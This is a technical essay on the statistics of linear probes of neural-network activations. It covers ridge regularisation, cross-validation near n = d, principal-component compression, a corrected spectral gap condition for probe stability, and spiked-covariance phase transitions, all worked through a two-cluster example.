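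Real representations have very uneven noise. In the experiment by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the Fisher probe beat difference of means by 16 points. So difference of means, the safer choice near n = d, may give up much of the available accuracy.

### Ridge regularisation removes the peak

Ridge regularisation lets a probe correct for uneven noise without trusting the smallest eigenvalues. It adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue before inverting:

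w = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹(μ̂₊ − μ̂₋),

where the hats mark estimates and I is the identity matrix. A direction with an estimated variance of 0.0001 would otherwise be stretched 10,000-fold. With λ = 0.1, the factor is just under 10. Directions with a variance well above λ hardly change. As λ shrinks to zero, the probe becomes the unregularised Fisher probe, and as λ grows very large, its direction becomes the difference of means.

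A small penalty is enough to prevent a collapse. With 4,096 examples from the two clusters, the unregularised probe has an accuracy of 50%. A penalty of λ = 0.01 raises this to 70%, λ = 0.1 to 80%, and λ = 1 to 88%, one point below difference of means. The best λ will be different for other data, because too strong a penalty removes the correction for uneven noise.

Hastie and colleagues proved that ridge regression with the best penalty has a lower error than the unregularised fit at every ratio of dimensions to examples, provided that the true weight vector has no special relation to the directions in which the features vary most. Its error also has no peak at n = d. If the true weights lie mainly along the directions of greatest variation, the best penalty can shrink to zero when dimensions far outnumber examples. Hastie and colleagues also showed that leave-one-out cross-validation, which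 holds out one example at a time, finds a penalty essentially as good as the best one.

### How cross-validation can hide a collapse

Cross-validation trains each probe on only part of the data, so the peak appears when that part contains d examples. With five folds, each probe trains on 80% of the examples, so the peak moves from n = d to n = 1.25d.

For the two clusters, a researcher with 5,120 examples would train each of the five cross-validation probes on 4,096 of them and record an accuracy of 50%, but a Fisher probe trained on all 5,120 would be 72% accurate. With 4,096 examples, cross-validation would overestimate the accuracy. The five probes would train on about 3,277 examples each and average 70%, but the final probe, trained on all 4,096, would be 50% accurate. A cross-validated score near the peak can therefore be wrong by 20 points in either direction, even if the researcher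 keeps the training and test examples separate. Plotting accuracy against n would reveal the problem.

Krämer found a subtler version in simulations with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero. The data had 90 variables (d = 90), and ten-fold cross-validation chose the strength of the penalty. The error peaked at n = 90 examples and again at n = 100, where each round of cross-validation trained on 90 examples. The peaks came from how the software set the penalty, not from inverting a covariance matrix, which the lasso doesn't do. The software expressed the penalty as a fraction of the size of the unregularised least-squares weights, which become enormous at n = d. A fraction chosen on the training folds was therefore badly wrong for the full dataset when either had about 90 examples. Rescaling the fraction to correct for the difference in weight size solved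 the problem. For probes, tuning the penalty in absolute units avoids it.

### Keeping only some principal components

Another way to avoid the peak is to reduce d. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which representations vary most. It needs no labels, so a researcher can run it on a large unlabelled collection and then train the probe on only the top k components.

Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, worked out the consequences for linear regression on Gaussian data in which one direction varies more than the rest. The peak moves to the point where the number of retained components equals the number of labelled examples. The variance has the same form as before, with k/n in place of d/n:

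variance = min(k/n, 1)/|k/n − 1| × (σ² + the signal that the discarded components leave as noise).

Discarding components also removes any signal they carry, an effect Njaradi and colleagues call missing signal. If the retained components are correlated with the discarded ones, the probe learns misleading weights for the retained ones, an effect called leaked signal.

Whether compression helps depends on how many labelled and unlabelled examples there are. With many unlabelled and few labelled examples, the best probe uses a small number of components. If unlabelled examples are also scarce, the estimated components are mostly noise, and it is better to keep them all. With plenty of labelled examples, there is little need to compress, because the probe can learn the weights in every direction. Stronger compression works better when the labels are noisier or when the label more closely matches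 the main directions of variation.

The gain can be large in the two-cluster example. The gap between the classes makes the variance along the line through the means 3.25, compared with 1 in every other direction, so the top component tends to align with that line even without labels. A probe based on the top component would be 87% accurate with 4,096 unlabelled examples and 93% accurate with 40,960, according to the formula that Njaradi and colleagues use for the component's accuracy. A handful of labelled examples would be enough to decide which end is positive. With fewer than about 810 unlabelled examples, however, the top component would be unrelated to the classes.

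The same method fails completely if something else varies more than the signal. Suppose the topic of a text added a variance of 10 along another direction, independently of the label. The top component would then follow the topic, and a probe restricted to it would have 50% accuracy. Keeping two components would restore the lost accuracy here, but a real network may have hundreds of stronger directions, and the researcher does not know how many. Compression discards the signal whenever the classes differ along a direction of low variance, which is also when difference of means does badly.

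Njaradi and colleagues tested their predictions on Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout training. They trained linear probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With 2,000 labelled examples, later snapshots benefited from stronger compression, as the theory predicts if more training gives better components. With larger labelled sets, accuracy rose steadily with k, the number of components kept. With only about 100 examples, the best k was large again, which they attributed to a weak match between sentiment and the main directions. Probes with k chosen by validation matched or beat probes that used all the components. The pattern was similar across nine language tasks and two model sizes. Corrupting the training labels lowered the best k.

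These experiments support the qualitative conclusions better than the exact formulas, which assume a single dominant direction and a probe fitted by closed-form regression. The spectrum of real activations fell off gradually, and most researchers train probes by other methods. The case with 100 examples is also a reason not to assume that fewer labels call for fewer components.

### A probe that scored below chance

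None of the mechanisms described so far can reduce expected accuracy below 50%. So when someone reported validation accuracies clearly under 50%, readers on the forum LessWrong asked why.

The exchange took place under the post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, which is mainly about whether language models encode combinations of unrelated features. The post used about 1,500 statements that place cities in countries and about 1,500 negations of them, with 5,120-dimensional representations from LLaMA-2-13B. It trained logistic regression probes on 80% of the statements, about 2,400, and validated them on the other 600, so r = 5,120/2,400 ≈ 2.1. As a control, it also probed the model with its weights shuffled, which should destroy any knowledge of geography. The puzzling scores, including the one for the probe of whether a statement was true, came from this control.

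With 600 independent validation examples, the standard error is about two percentage points, so chance could explain an accuracy of 48%, but is very unlikely to explain one far below 50%. Overfitting was certainly possible at r = 2.1, but overfitting to noise makes a probe's predictions on new examples random rather than systematically wrong.

The author suggested that the split into training and validation sets was itself the cause. The full dataset was balanced, so a country's name did not predict whether a statement was true. Suppose it contained ten statements about India, five true and five false. If the training set happens to receive all five true ones and three false ones, the probe can learn to associate "India" with truth, but the two statements left for validation are both false. Any accidental link between a country and truth in the training set must be reversed in the validation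 set. If a probe judged the India statements only by the majority in its training set, its accuracy on the held-out ones would average 28% over random splits of eight and two, counting a tie as a coin toss.

This explanation accounts for the direction of the effect, which overfitting alone does not, and the reader who had raised the question accepted it. The small number of examples per dimension still matters because it lets the probe fit such accidental patterns. The negated statements may have added to the problem. Each one mentions the same city as its original but has the opposite label, so a probe that recognised only the city would get a validation statement wrong if the other statement in the pair was in the training set.

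The direct evidence is weaker than the argument. The author reran the probes on 10,000 inputs to check that a larger dataset would not give scores far below 50%. But those inputs consisted of random text followed by unrelated words, and had different labels, so the rerun changed both the size and the structure of the data. A reader proposed a cleaner test: drawing the training and test sets at random with replacement from the original statements, so that the contents of one would no longer determine the contents of the other. The discussion contains no result from that test. Keeping all the statements about a city, or about a country, on the same side of the split would also separate the two explanations.

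## The spectral gap condition for a stable probe

A probe that keeps only the top k principal components works well only if the sample yields nearly the same components as unlimited data would. Huang turned this requirement into a general test of whether to trust a probe, the Spectral Identifiability Principle. According to the principle, a probe is stable if the error in the estimated second-moment matrix is smaller than the gap between the matrix's k-th and (k+1)-th eigenvalues. Most of the reasoning is sound, but the threshold is wrong because the error has to be smaller than half the gap.

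### The matrix, the gap and the error

The condition starts from the second-moment matrix

Γ = E[h hᵀ],

where h is the representation of a random input and E takes the average over all inputs from the source. The eigenvectors of Γ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the mean square of the representations' coordinates along its direction. Huang calls Γ the Fisher operator, although it is not the Fisher information of classical statistics and takes no account of the labels.

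Sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, and let U be the d-by-k matrix whose columns are the first k eigenvectors. These columns span the top-k eigenspace. The spectral gap is

gap = λ_k − λ_{k+1}.

If the gap were zero, there would be no basis for including the k-th direction in the subspace rather than the next one, even with unlimited data.

A researcher with n examples can compute only the estimate Γ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ and its top-k eigenspace, Û. The estimation error e is the operator norm of Γ̂ − Γ, the largest factor by which this difference can stretch a vector. It is also the largest error in the estimated mean square along any single direction.

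In the two-cluster example, with the origin midway between the means, the top eigenvalue is 3.25 and all the others are 1, so the gap for k = 1 is 2.25. The same kind of calculation as before gives an e of about 3.0 with 4,096 examples, 1.12 with 20,480 and 0.76 with 40,960.

Huang prefers Γ to the covariance matrix, arguing that subtracting the average representation would remove structure related to the label. This is true only of the within-class covariance, because the covariance of all the examples together still contains the difference between the class means. Leaving the average in can also inflate e. Suppose both clusters moved 20 units from the origin in an unrelated direction. The average representation would become the top direction and the line through the class means would become the second, so k would have to be 2. The gap would still be 2.25, but with 20,480 examples e would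 rise from 1.12 to about 9.1, even though the sample would locate the subspace about as accurately as before. Subtracting the average first avoids this increase.

### From a wrong matrix to wrong predictions

Huang's proof has four steps. It begins with the eigenvectors. Let Θ be the largest angle between the true subspace and the estimated one, so that Θ = 0 if they coincide and 90 degrees if some direction in one is perpendicular to all of the other. Huang cites a theorem by Davis and Kahan for the bound

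sin Θ ≤ e/gap.

The next step turns this angle into a change in the probe's score. The best linear probe within the true subspace has the score s(h) = aᵀUᵀh, where a is a vector of k weights with length 1. The estimated probe has the score ŝ(h) = aᵀÛᵀh. If no representation is longer than B, then according to Huang

|ŝ(h) − s(h)| ≤ (1 + √2) B sin Θ.

If the axes of U and Û are first aligned as closely as possible, replacing U with Û moves the weight vector by at most √2 sin Θ, and the score changes by at most that distance times the length of h. Huang includes the extra 1 to allow for a different choice of axes within the subspace, but it isn't enough. Eigenvectors have no natural sign, so software may return −U instead of U, which reverses every prediction when k = 1 even though Θ is zero. The bound therefore requires the alignment, which makes the extra 1 unnecessary.

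A researcher would normally get this alignment by fitting the k weights to labelled examples in the estimated subspace. The theorem instead uses the true best weights a, so it leaves out the error in learning them. Because of this error, an unregularised Fisher probe with 50 labelled examples in a 50-dimensional subspace would collapse even if the subspace were exactly right.

The third step is about examples near the boundary. A change in score can reverse a prediction only if it is at least as large as the original score's distance from zero. The margin condition limits how many examples are that close:

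P(|s(h)| ≤ t) ≤ C tᵏ′ for every t > 0.

Here C is a constant, and the exponent k′ (κ in Huang's notation) determines how fast the limit on the share of examples in a band around the boundary shrinks as the band narrows. Halving the band's width halves the limit when k′ = 1 and quarters it when k′ = 2. The two clusters satisfy the condition with k′ = 1 and C ≈ 0.35.

Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, use the same argument for classifiers that estimate the probability of a label and choose the more likely label. Their condition limits how often the true probability is close to one half. The condition imposes no restriction when its exponent is 0, and an infinite exponent means the probability always stays some distance from one half. Huang applies the idea to the score of a linear probe.

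Putting the three steps together gives the risk bound. If f is the prediction of the best probe in the subspace and f̂ the prediction of the estimated one, then

P(f̂ ≠ f) ≤ C [(1 + √2) B × min(1, e/gap)]ᵏ′.

This limits only how often the two probes disagree, so both can still often be wrong. If the top-k eigenspace contains little information about the label, the bound can be small even for a probe whose accuracy is close to chance.

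The last step limits e itself. Each example contributes one matrix, hᵢhᵢᵀ, and Γ̂ is the average of n such matrices. The matrix Bernstein inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

e ≤ √(2vL/n) + 2RL/(3n), where L = log(2d/δ).

One example's matrix can differ from Γ by at most R = B² + ‖Γ‖, where ‖Γ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Γ. The operator norm of E[(hhᵀ − Γ)²], written v, serves as the variance. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (Tropp, 2015) presents the inequality as the matrix version of a classical result about sums of independent random numbers. The matrix version differs mainly in how it measures variance and in having the number of dimensions inside the logarithm.

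From this bound, Huang derives a sufficient number of examples:

n ≥ (2R²/9v) L and n ≥ (32v/gap²) L.

If the condition on the left holds, the term with R is no larger than the term with v. If the other condition also holds, the limit on e falls to half the spectral gap. Once both hold, the risk bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−k′/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. When k′ = 1, using four times as many examples halves the bound.

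### A 90-degree error below the threshold

Huang's stated rule is that the probe is stable whenever e < gap. Two small matrices disprove it. Let

Γ = diag(1, 0) and Γ̂ = diag(0.49, 0.51),

where diag lists the entries on the diagonal and all the other entries are zero. The gap is 1 and e is 0.51, so the rule is satisfied, and Huang's bound on the angle would allow a rotation of at most 31 degrees. But the leading direction of Γ is the first axis and the leading direction of Γ̂ is the second, so it has turned by 90 degrees. If the label depended only on the first activation, a probe restricted to the estimated direction would see only the second.

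No sample from a source with Γ = diag(1, 0) could produce this estimate, because the second activation is always zero. Adding 1 to every diagonal entry gives an example that can occur. A sample from a source with Γ = diag(2, 1) can give Γ̂ = diag(1.49, 1.51), with the same gap, error and rotation as before.

The mistake lies in the denominator of the Davis–Kahan bound. In the form that statisticians usually apply to the top k directions, the theorem is

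sin Θ ≤ e/(λ_k − λ̂_{k+1}),

provided that the denominator is positive. It contains a true eigenvalue from inside the subspace and an estimated one from outside it. In the example the denominator is 2 − 1.49 = 0.51, so the bound equals 1 and permits a right angle.

Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, had already pointed out that several papers put the true gap in the denominator without justification. They proved a version of the theorem that allows the true gap, with an extra factor of 2 in the bound. Huang's reference list includes their paper.

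The repair takes two lines. By Weyl's inequality, an error of size e moves each eigenvalue in the sorted list by at most e. So λ̂_{k+1} is at most λ_{k+1} + e, and the denominator is at least gap − e. If e is no more than half the gap, then gap − e is at least half the gap, and

sin Θ ≤ e/(gap − e) ≤ 2e/gap.

The correct condition for a stable subspace is therefore e < gap/2. When e is at least half the gap, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the inequality gives no constraint. *Spatial Kernel Restricted Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Miao, Qu and Zhang, 2026) proves the same inequality in the same way for the singular vectors of any matrix, in work on linking measurements taken at different places.

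No constant smaller than 2 would work at every error size. Yu and colleagues give an example with true eigenvalues of 3 and 1 in which an error barely above half the gap turns the subspace by 90 degrees. For smaller errors, a more precise bound is available. Seelmann (2013), in *Notes on the sin 2Θ theorem*, restates a result of Davis and Kahan which implies that, for e below half the gap,

Θ ≤ ½ arcsin(2e/gap) < 45°,

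and he gives two-by-two matrices that reach this limit exactly. When e is a tenth of the gap, the angle is at most 5.8 degrees. At a quarter of the gap it is at most 15 degrees, and at four tenths 26.6 degrees. Huang's formula would give 23.6 degrees in the last case, so it is slightly wrong even when e is safely below half the gap. The discrepancy in sin Θ is never more than a factor of √2 there. Above half the gap there is no such limit, and the angle can jump to 90 degrees.

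Huang's derivation of the sample size already requires the limit on e to be at most half the gap, so the correction invalidates the headline rule but not the sample-size formula.

### What the formulas require in 4,096 dimensions

In the main text, Huang shortens the sample-size formula to n ≳ log d/gap², where ≳ omits a constant factor. In this form, the required sample size seems to depend very little on the number of dimensions. For the two clusters, log d/gap² is about 1.6, but the full formula with δ = 0.05 gives about 1,010,000 examples. Nearly all of the difference comes from v, which is about 13,300 here.

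The short form, log d/gap², can't serve as a practical guide because it depends on the units of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 would multiply the gap by 100 and divide log d/gap² by 10,000, even though the examples would be no more informative. In the full formula, v also grows by a factor of 10,000, which cancels the change.

Tropp's worked example shows how v depends on the number of dimensions, d. If the squared length of every representation is at most B², v is at most B²‖Γ‖. The squared length is a sum over d activations, so it usually grows in proportion to d. The number of examples that guarantees a given relative accuracy then grows like d log d instead of log d.

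For Gaussian data, Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, removed the logarithm. They proved that the average size of e equals

‖Γ‖ × max(√(ρ/n), ρ/n)

up to a constant factor, where ρ is the effective rank: the sum of all the eigenvalues divided by the largest. (Their data have mean zero, so Γ is also the covariance.) The effective rank is d if the activations vary equally in all directions, and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. For the two clusters it is about 1,261. Two layers with the same number of dimensions can therefore need very different numbers of examples.

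The risk bound is looser still. Representations in the two-cluster example have length about 64. With 20,480 examples, e is about half the gap, and the bound on the probability of disagreement is about 27, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The top component would actually be 20 degrees off the true line, and a probe along it would disagree with the best probe on about 4% of new examples. The bound would not fall to 10% until n reached about a billion.

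The bound is loose because the step from angle to score allows for a representation that points entirely in the direction of the error, whereas a typical vector in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. At an angle of 20 degrees, the score of a typical example changes by about 0.36, but the bound, (1 + √2) B sin Θ, is about 53. So although the theorem explains why accuracy should improve as e/gap falls, researchers can't use it to predict a probe's accuracy.

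### The recipe for a real network

Huang tested the principle only on simulated data but also wrote a procedure for applying it to a trained network:

1. Run the frozen model on the examples and collect the representations from one layer. Check whether a few extreme values dominate, for example with the kurtosis, which is 3 for Gaussian data and much higher for heavy-tailed data.
2. If they do, clip the extreme values or replace them with the nearest ordinary ones.
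3. Compute Γ̂ and its largest eigenvalues, using a fast approximate method if the network is large.
4. Compute the observed gap, λ̂_k − λ̂_{k+1}. If it is small, collect more examples, try another k, or add a little ridge regularisation.
5. Split the examples into halves A and B with the same mix of classes, and estimate the error as ê = ½‖Γ̂_A − Γ̂_B‖.
6. Pass the probe if ê is smaller than the observed gap, and fail it otherwise.
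7. For heavy-tailed data, repeat the calculation with clipping thresholds from the 80th to the 98th percentile and keep the one with the lowest ratio of ê to the gap.
8. Estimate the required number of examples as a constant times log d/gap², with the constant chosen so that the ratio would be about 0.5 or less.
9. Report the spectrum, the ratio, the verdict and the probe's accuracy.

Some of this advice does not work. Ridge regularisation adds the same constant to every eigenvalue, so it leaves the gap unchanged. Choosing the clipping threshold that gives the lowest ratio makes the ratio look lower than it would be on fresh data, and clipping also changes the matrix the researcher is estimating. The target ratio of 0.5 for choosing the sample size agrees with the corrected condition, but the pass mark is still 1.

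The difference between the two halves is a reasonable basis for the split-half estimate. If E_A and E_B are the errors of the two halves, the error of the full estimate is ½(E_A + E_B), and half the difference between the halves is ½(E_A − E_B). The researcher can compute this difference without knowing the true matrix Γ, which cancels out. When the two errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum and difference have the same distribution, so ê is typically about as large as e.

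When the number of dimensions is large relative to the number of examples, ê tends to underestimate the true error. Sample eigenvalues overshoot the true ones by more than they undershoot, and subtraction cancels part of the overshoot. For the two clusters with 20,480 examples, ê would be about 1.01, while the true error is 1.12.

Dependence between the halves is a more serious problem. If each text supplies ten representations and the researcher splits them at random, both halves will contain representations of the same texts. Anything unusual about those texts affects both estimates in the same way, so it cancels out of the difference between them. Keeping all the representations of a text in the same half prevents this.

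### Why the observed gap needs a stricter rule

The recipe also uses the observed gap in place of the true one. By Weyl's inequality, λ̂_k and λ̂_{k+1} can each be off by up to e in opposite directions, so the observed gap can differ from the true gap by up to 2e. For example, if the true eigenvalues are 1.3 and 1.0 and the estimates are 1.5 and 0.8, the error is 0.2, and the observed gap is 0.7 instead of 0.3.

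An observed gap can appear even when there is no true gap. The true eigenvalues of pure unit noise in 4,096 dimensions are all equal, but a sample of 400 points has only 400 nonzero eigenvalues, the smallest of which is about 4.8. The observed gap at k = 400 is therefore about 4.8. Here ê would be about 15, so the recipe would correctly fail the probe.

This check would not catch every false gap. Swapping the matrices in the earlier example gives Γ = diag(1.49, 1.51) and Γ̂ = diag(2, 1). The observed gap is 1 and the error e is 0.51, so the probe would pass even if e were estimated perfectly. But the estimated direction is again perpendicular to the true one.

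Miao and colleagues derive a rule that needs only the observed gap and an upper limit ε on the error. The true gap is at least the observed gap minus 2ε. If the observed gap is more than 4ε, the true gap must be more than 2ε, which is the corrected condition. They then obtain

sin Θ ≤ 2ε/(observed gap − 2ε).

A less demanding rule follows from a remark by Seelmann that the two matrices can exchange roles. The angle between the subspaces is the same whichever matrix counts as the original, so the observed gap can take the place of the true one in his bound:

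Θ ≤ ½ arcsin(2ε/observed gap), if ε is below half the observed gap.

When the observed gap is exactly 4ε, this limits the angle to 15 degrees, while Miao and colleagues' formula allows up to 90. An error below half the observed gap is therefore enough to show from the data that the subspace is less than 45 degrees off. The stricter requirement, an error below a quarter of the observed gap, is necessary only to guarantee that the error is also below half the true gap.

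The rules require very different numbers of examples. For the two clusters with k = 1, each condition is first met at about the following number.

| Condition | Examples needed | Actual angle |
|---|---|---|
| e below the true gap (Huang's theorem) | 6,400 | 34° |
| ê below the observed gap (Huang's recipe) | 13,400 | 25° |
| e below half the true gap (corrected theorem) | 20,500 | 20° |
| e below half the observed gap | 36,300 | 15° |
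| e below a quarter of the observed gap | 101,000 | 9° |
| Huang's full sample-size formula, δ = 0.05 | 1,010,000 | 3° |

The angles are far below the worst cases because the error here is random noise spread over thousands of directions. An error close to half the gap can turn a subspace by 90 degrees only if it is concentrated on the directions it swaps.

The rules based on the observed gap carry a guarantee only if ε is an upper limit on the error, and ê is a single estimate from one random split, not an upper limit. Miao and colleagues similarly warn that their own error limit loses its stated confidence level if researchers insert estimates for the unknown quantities in it. A bootstrap at least shows how much the error might vary. It draws many new samples with replacement from the original examples and measures how far each sample's matrix is from Γ̂. In *Bootstrapping the Operator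 Norm in High Dimensions*, Lopes, Erichson and Mahoney (2019) studied how well this approximates the true distribution of the error. They had found many theoretical bounds on the error but few tools for estimating it numerically.

*Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Wang and Ramdas, 2024) gives a limit on the error with a guaranteed confidence level. It replaces the unknown v in the matrix Bernstein inequality with an estimate from the squared differences between pairs of examples' matrices, and adds a small correction for the error in that estimate. The researcher needs to know only the maximum length of a representation, which clipping can enforce. As n grows, the leading term approaches the value it would have if v were known. For the two clusters with 20,480 examples, however, the leading term at 95% confidence would be about 4.0, more than three times the actual error. It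 would fall below half the observed gap only with about 310,000 examples.

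## How well the spectral gap predicts probe failure

Huang tested the principle on data drawn from Gaussian and Student-t mixtures. A Student-t distribution looks like a Gaussian but produces extreme values more often. Huang used samples of 100 to 1,000 examples and ran each experiment with 100 random seeds. Huang chose the distributions and could therefore compute the true matrix, the estimation error e and the best classifier exactly.

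### A transition near 500 examples

One experiment compared the estimated subspace with the true one. Huang plotted sin Θ against e/gap, and every point lay below the line sin Θ = e/gap, as the theorem predicts. This supports the theorem less than it seems to, because random samples rarely come close to violating the bound, even though it is false in general. Also, when e exceeds the gap, no point can lie above the line, because a sine is never greater than 1.

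Another experiment measured how often the probe was wrong, relative to the best classifier, as n changed. Huang reports a sharp transition near n = 500 but describes its direction inconsistently, writing in the text that the error rises at about 500 examples and in the figure's caption that it drops when e is about equal to the gap. The theory predicts a drop as n grows, because more examples make e smaller, so the text makes sense only if it describes what happens as the sample shrinks.

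Huang also writes that the theoretical and observed boundaries coincide. Readers can't check this, because the description of the experiments gives neither the number of dimensions nor the size of the gap. The figure of 500 comes from those unstated settings, so it is not a guide to how many examples another probe needs.

Huang leaves real representations to future work and expects transitions in large networks to be less sharp.

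### Heavy tails and clipping

Extreme values make the second-moment matrix harder to estimate because the matrix is built from squares, so the estimation error depends on fourth powers. For a single Gaussian activation with unit variance, the estimate of its mean square from n examples has variance 2/n. If the activation instead follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to unit variance, the estimate's variance is 8/n, and the same precision takes four times as many examples. With four degrees of freedom or fewer, the estimate's variance is infinite.

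A single extreme example can create a new leading direction. A typical representation in the two-cluster example has length 64, so in a sample of 1,000 it adds 64²/1,000 ≈ 4.1 to the matrix along its own direction. A representation ten times as long would add about 410, far more than the true mean square of 3.25 along the line through the class means, so the top component would point toward the outlier.

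Huang tried clipping at levels from the 40th to the 99.5th percentile. Clipping made almost no difference to the Gaussian data. With Student-t data, too little clipping left e large, while too much shrank the gap. Huang summarises the trade-off as

sin Θ ≈ constant × √(v(q)/n)/gap(q),

where q is the clipping level and v(q) is the variance of the clipped data. The best q lay between 0.51 and 0.53 across all the seeds, and it stayed there when Huang varied the heaviness of the tails.

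That result doesn't fit the recipe for real networks, which covers only values of q from 0.80 to 0.98. If q refers to the absolute size of a value, the best setting in the simulations clips nearly half of all values, far more than a few outliers. The simulations also clipped the probe's outputs, while the recipe clips the activations, and there is no reason to expect the same level to suit both.

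Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, handle outliers without a clipping level. They study a matrix that approximates how one layer's activations turn into the next layer's. They split the examples into blocks, compute the second-moment matrices separately in each block and take the geometric median, which is the matrix with the smallest total distance to the blocks' matrices. An extreme example can then distort only the matrices from its own block. Their guarantee requires finite fourth moments and, for 95% confidence, 24 blocks.

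Dhor and Chen tested the method on three language models but did not find the advantage they had predicted. Raw activations are known to contain extreme values, but the features they computed from those activations mostly had light tails. So it is worth measuring the tails of the probe's inputs before correcting for heavy tails.

### A matrix without labels

The second-moment matrix Γ = E[h hᵀ] doesn't contain the label, although Huang describes it as capturing the relation between the representation and the label. Shuffling every label in a dataset would leave the gap, the estimation error and the verdict unchanged, but the probe's accuracy would fall to chance.

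The condition can therefore be wrong in either direction, and two activations are enough to show it. Suppose the second activation equals the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its mean square is 1.25. The first activation follows the topic of the text, has a mean square of 10 and is unrelated to the label. Then

Γ = diag(10, 1.25),

and the gap for k = 1 is 8.75. With 100 examples, e is usually below 3, so the probe passes even the corrected condition, e < gap/2. But the top component is the topic, and a probe that uses only this component is right half the time. A threshold on the second activation would be right 97.7% of the time.

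If the mean square of the first activation falls to 1.25, Γ becomes 1.25 times the identity matrix. The spectral gap is then zero, so the condition fails however many examples the researcher collects. Yet a difference-of-means probe trained on both activations would be about 97% accurate with only 50 examples.

Even when the leading directions do contain the concept, the theorem leaves out the error in learning how to weight them.

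### Where a leading direction is really lost

Huang writes in the abstract that closing the gap causes a phase-transition-like instability. The theorem can't establish this, because it only puts an upper limit on the error. When e/gap is large, that limit is so high that the probe could be fine or useless. Proving a sharp transition also requires showing that the direction is lost beyond the threshold.

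Statisticians have such a proof for the spiked covariance model, which Johnstone proposed to explain why a few sample eigenvalues are often much larger than the rest. One of his examples was 162 recordings of a speech sound, each measured at 256 points. In the simplest version of the model, every true eigenvalue is 1 except the largest, which is 1 + g, so the spectral gap for k = 1 is g.

Noise in a finite sample has leading directions too. If the noise has unit variance, its sample variance along the noisiest direction is about (1 + √r)², where r is the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. With 400 examples in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 17.6, and a real signal has to produce a larger sample variance to be distinguishable from the noise.

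Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) worked out how strong the signal must be in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. The critical value is g = √r. Below it, the largest sample eigenvalue approaches (1 + √r)², just as it would if there were no signal. Above it, the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the others and approaches

(1 + g)(1 + r/g).

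Their proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many examples as dimensions, and they conjectured that the critical value is the same for real-valued data. Bloemendal and Virág (2010), in *Limits of spiked random matrices I*, proved the conjecture for a single spike, including the distribution of the largest eigenvalue close to the transition. Baik and Silverstein, in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, derived the limits of the eigenvalues without assuming Gaussian data.

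For a probe, the direction matters more than the eigenvalue. Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, found that the sample eigenvectors also go through a phase transition. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, derived the angle with fairly simple linear algebra. If Θ is the angle between the top sample component and the true leading direction, then as n and d grow together,

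- cos² Θ = 0 if n is below d/g²,
- cos² Θ = (1 − r/g²)/(1 + r/g) if n is above d/g².

Nadler's version holds for any signal with a finite fourth moment and any ratio of dimensions to examples, so it applies to the two-cluster example, where the signal is the class itself. In that example, g is 2.25, so the threshold is 4,096/2.25² ≈ 810 examples.

If the gap is measured in units of the noise variance, the threshold is d/gap², so doubling the number of dimensions d doubles the threshold. A weaker signal raises it faster. The gap is m²/4, where m is the distance between the class means, so halving m multiplies the threshold by 16, from about 810 to about 12,900.

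The estimate can be inaccurate even above the threshold. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* quotes an equivalent formula from Johnstone and Lu and concludes that the estimated direction converges to the true one only if d/n shrinks to zero. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) recounts that Johnstone and Paul distinguish this "eigenvector inconsistency" from the spreading and the bias of the sample eigenvalues. All three effects appear in the two-cluster example with 4,096 examples. The noise eigenvalues, which should all be 1, spread from 0 to 4. The top eigenvalue is about 4.69 instead of 3.25, and the top component is 42 degrees off the true line.

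The transition is perfectly sharp only in the limit. Nadler shows that there is no single cut-off for finite n and d, but that in an individual dataset the top component can still switch suddenly from the true direction to a random one. This happens when the largest eigenvalue due to noise exceeds the one due to the signal.

### The thresholds compared

The next table shows the results of these formulas for the two clusters. The "top component" column gives the accuracy of a probe that uses only the top sample component, with a few labels to decide which end is positive. The other two probes use labels for all n examples.

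| Examples n | e/gap | Top component | Difference of means | Fisher, unregularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 7.4 | 50% | 74% | 73% |
| 810 | 4.2 | about 50% | 80% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 65% | 81% | 78% |
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 80% | 86% | 78% |
| 4,096 | 1.3 | 87% | 89% | 50% |
| 6,400 | 1.0 | 89% | 91% | 79% |
| 20,500 | 0.5 | 92% | 92% | 90% |

The top component improves fastest between 810 and 2,000 examples, while e is still two to four times the gap. When e equals the gap, at about 6,400 examples, accuracy is already 89% and rising slowly. The corrected condition, e < gap/2, is met only at about 20,500 examples. The full sample-size formula in Huang's proof requires about 1,010,000 examples, roughly 1,250 times the number at which the direction becomes detectable.

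The mismatch isn't peculiar to these clusters. At the transition √r equals g, and the estimation error is 2√r + r, so

e/gap = 2 + g,

with g measured in units of the noise variance. In this model, a leading direction always becomes detectable while e is more than twice the gap, and nothing special happens when the two are equal.

The difference-of-means probe has no such threshold. It is 80% accurate with 810 examples, when the top component is still no better than guessing, because the labels tell it which examples to average. The two formulas turn out to be closely related. If Θ_T is the angle for the top component and Θ_D the angle for difference of means, then in the two-cluster example

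cos² Θ_T = cos² Θ_D × (1 − 810/n).

The last factor accounts for having to find the direction without labels. It is zero at 810 examples, 0.5 at 1,620 and 0.96 at 20,500, where labels would hardly help to find the direction.

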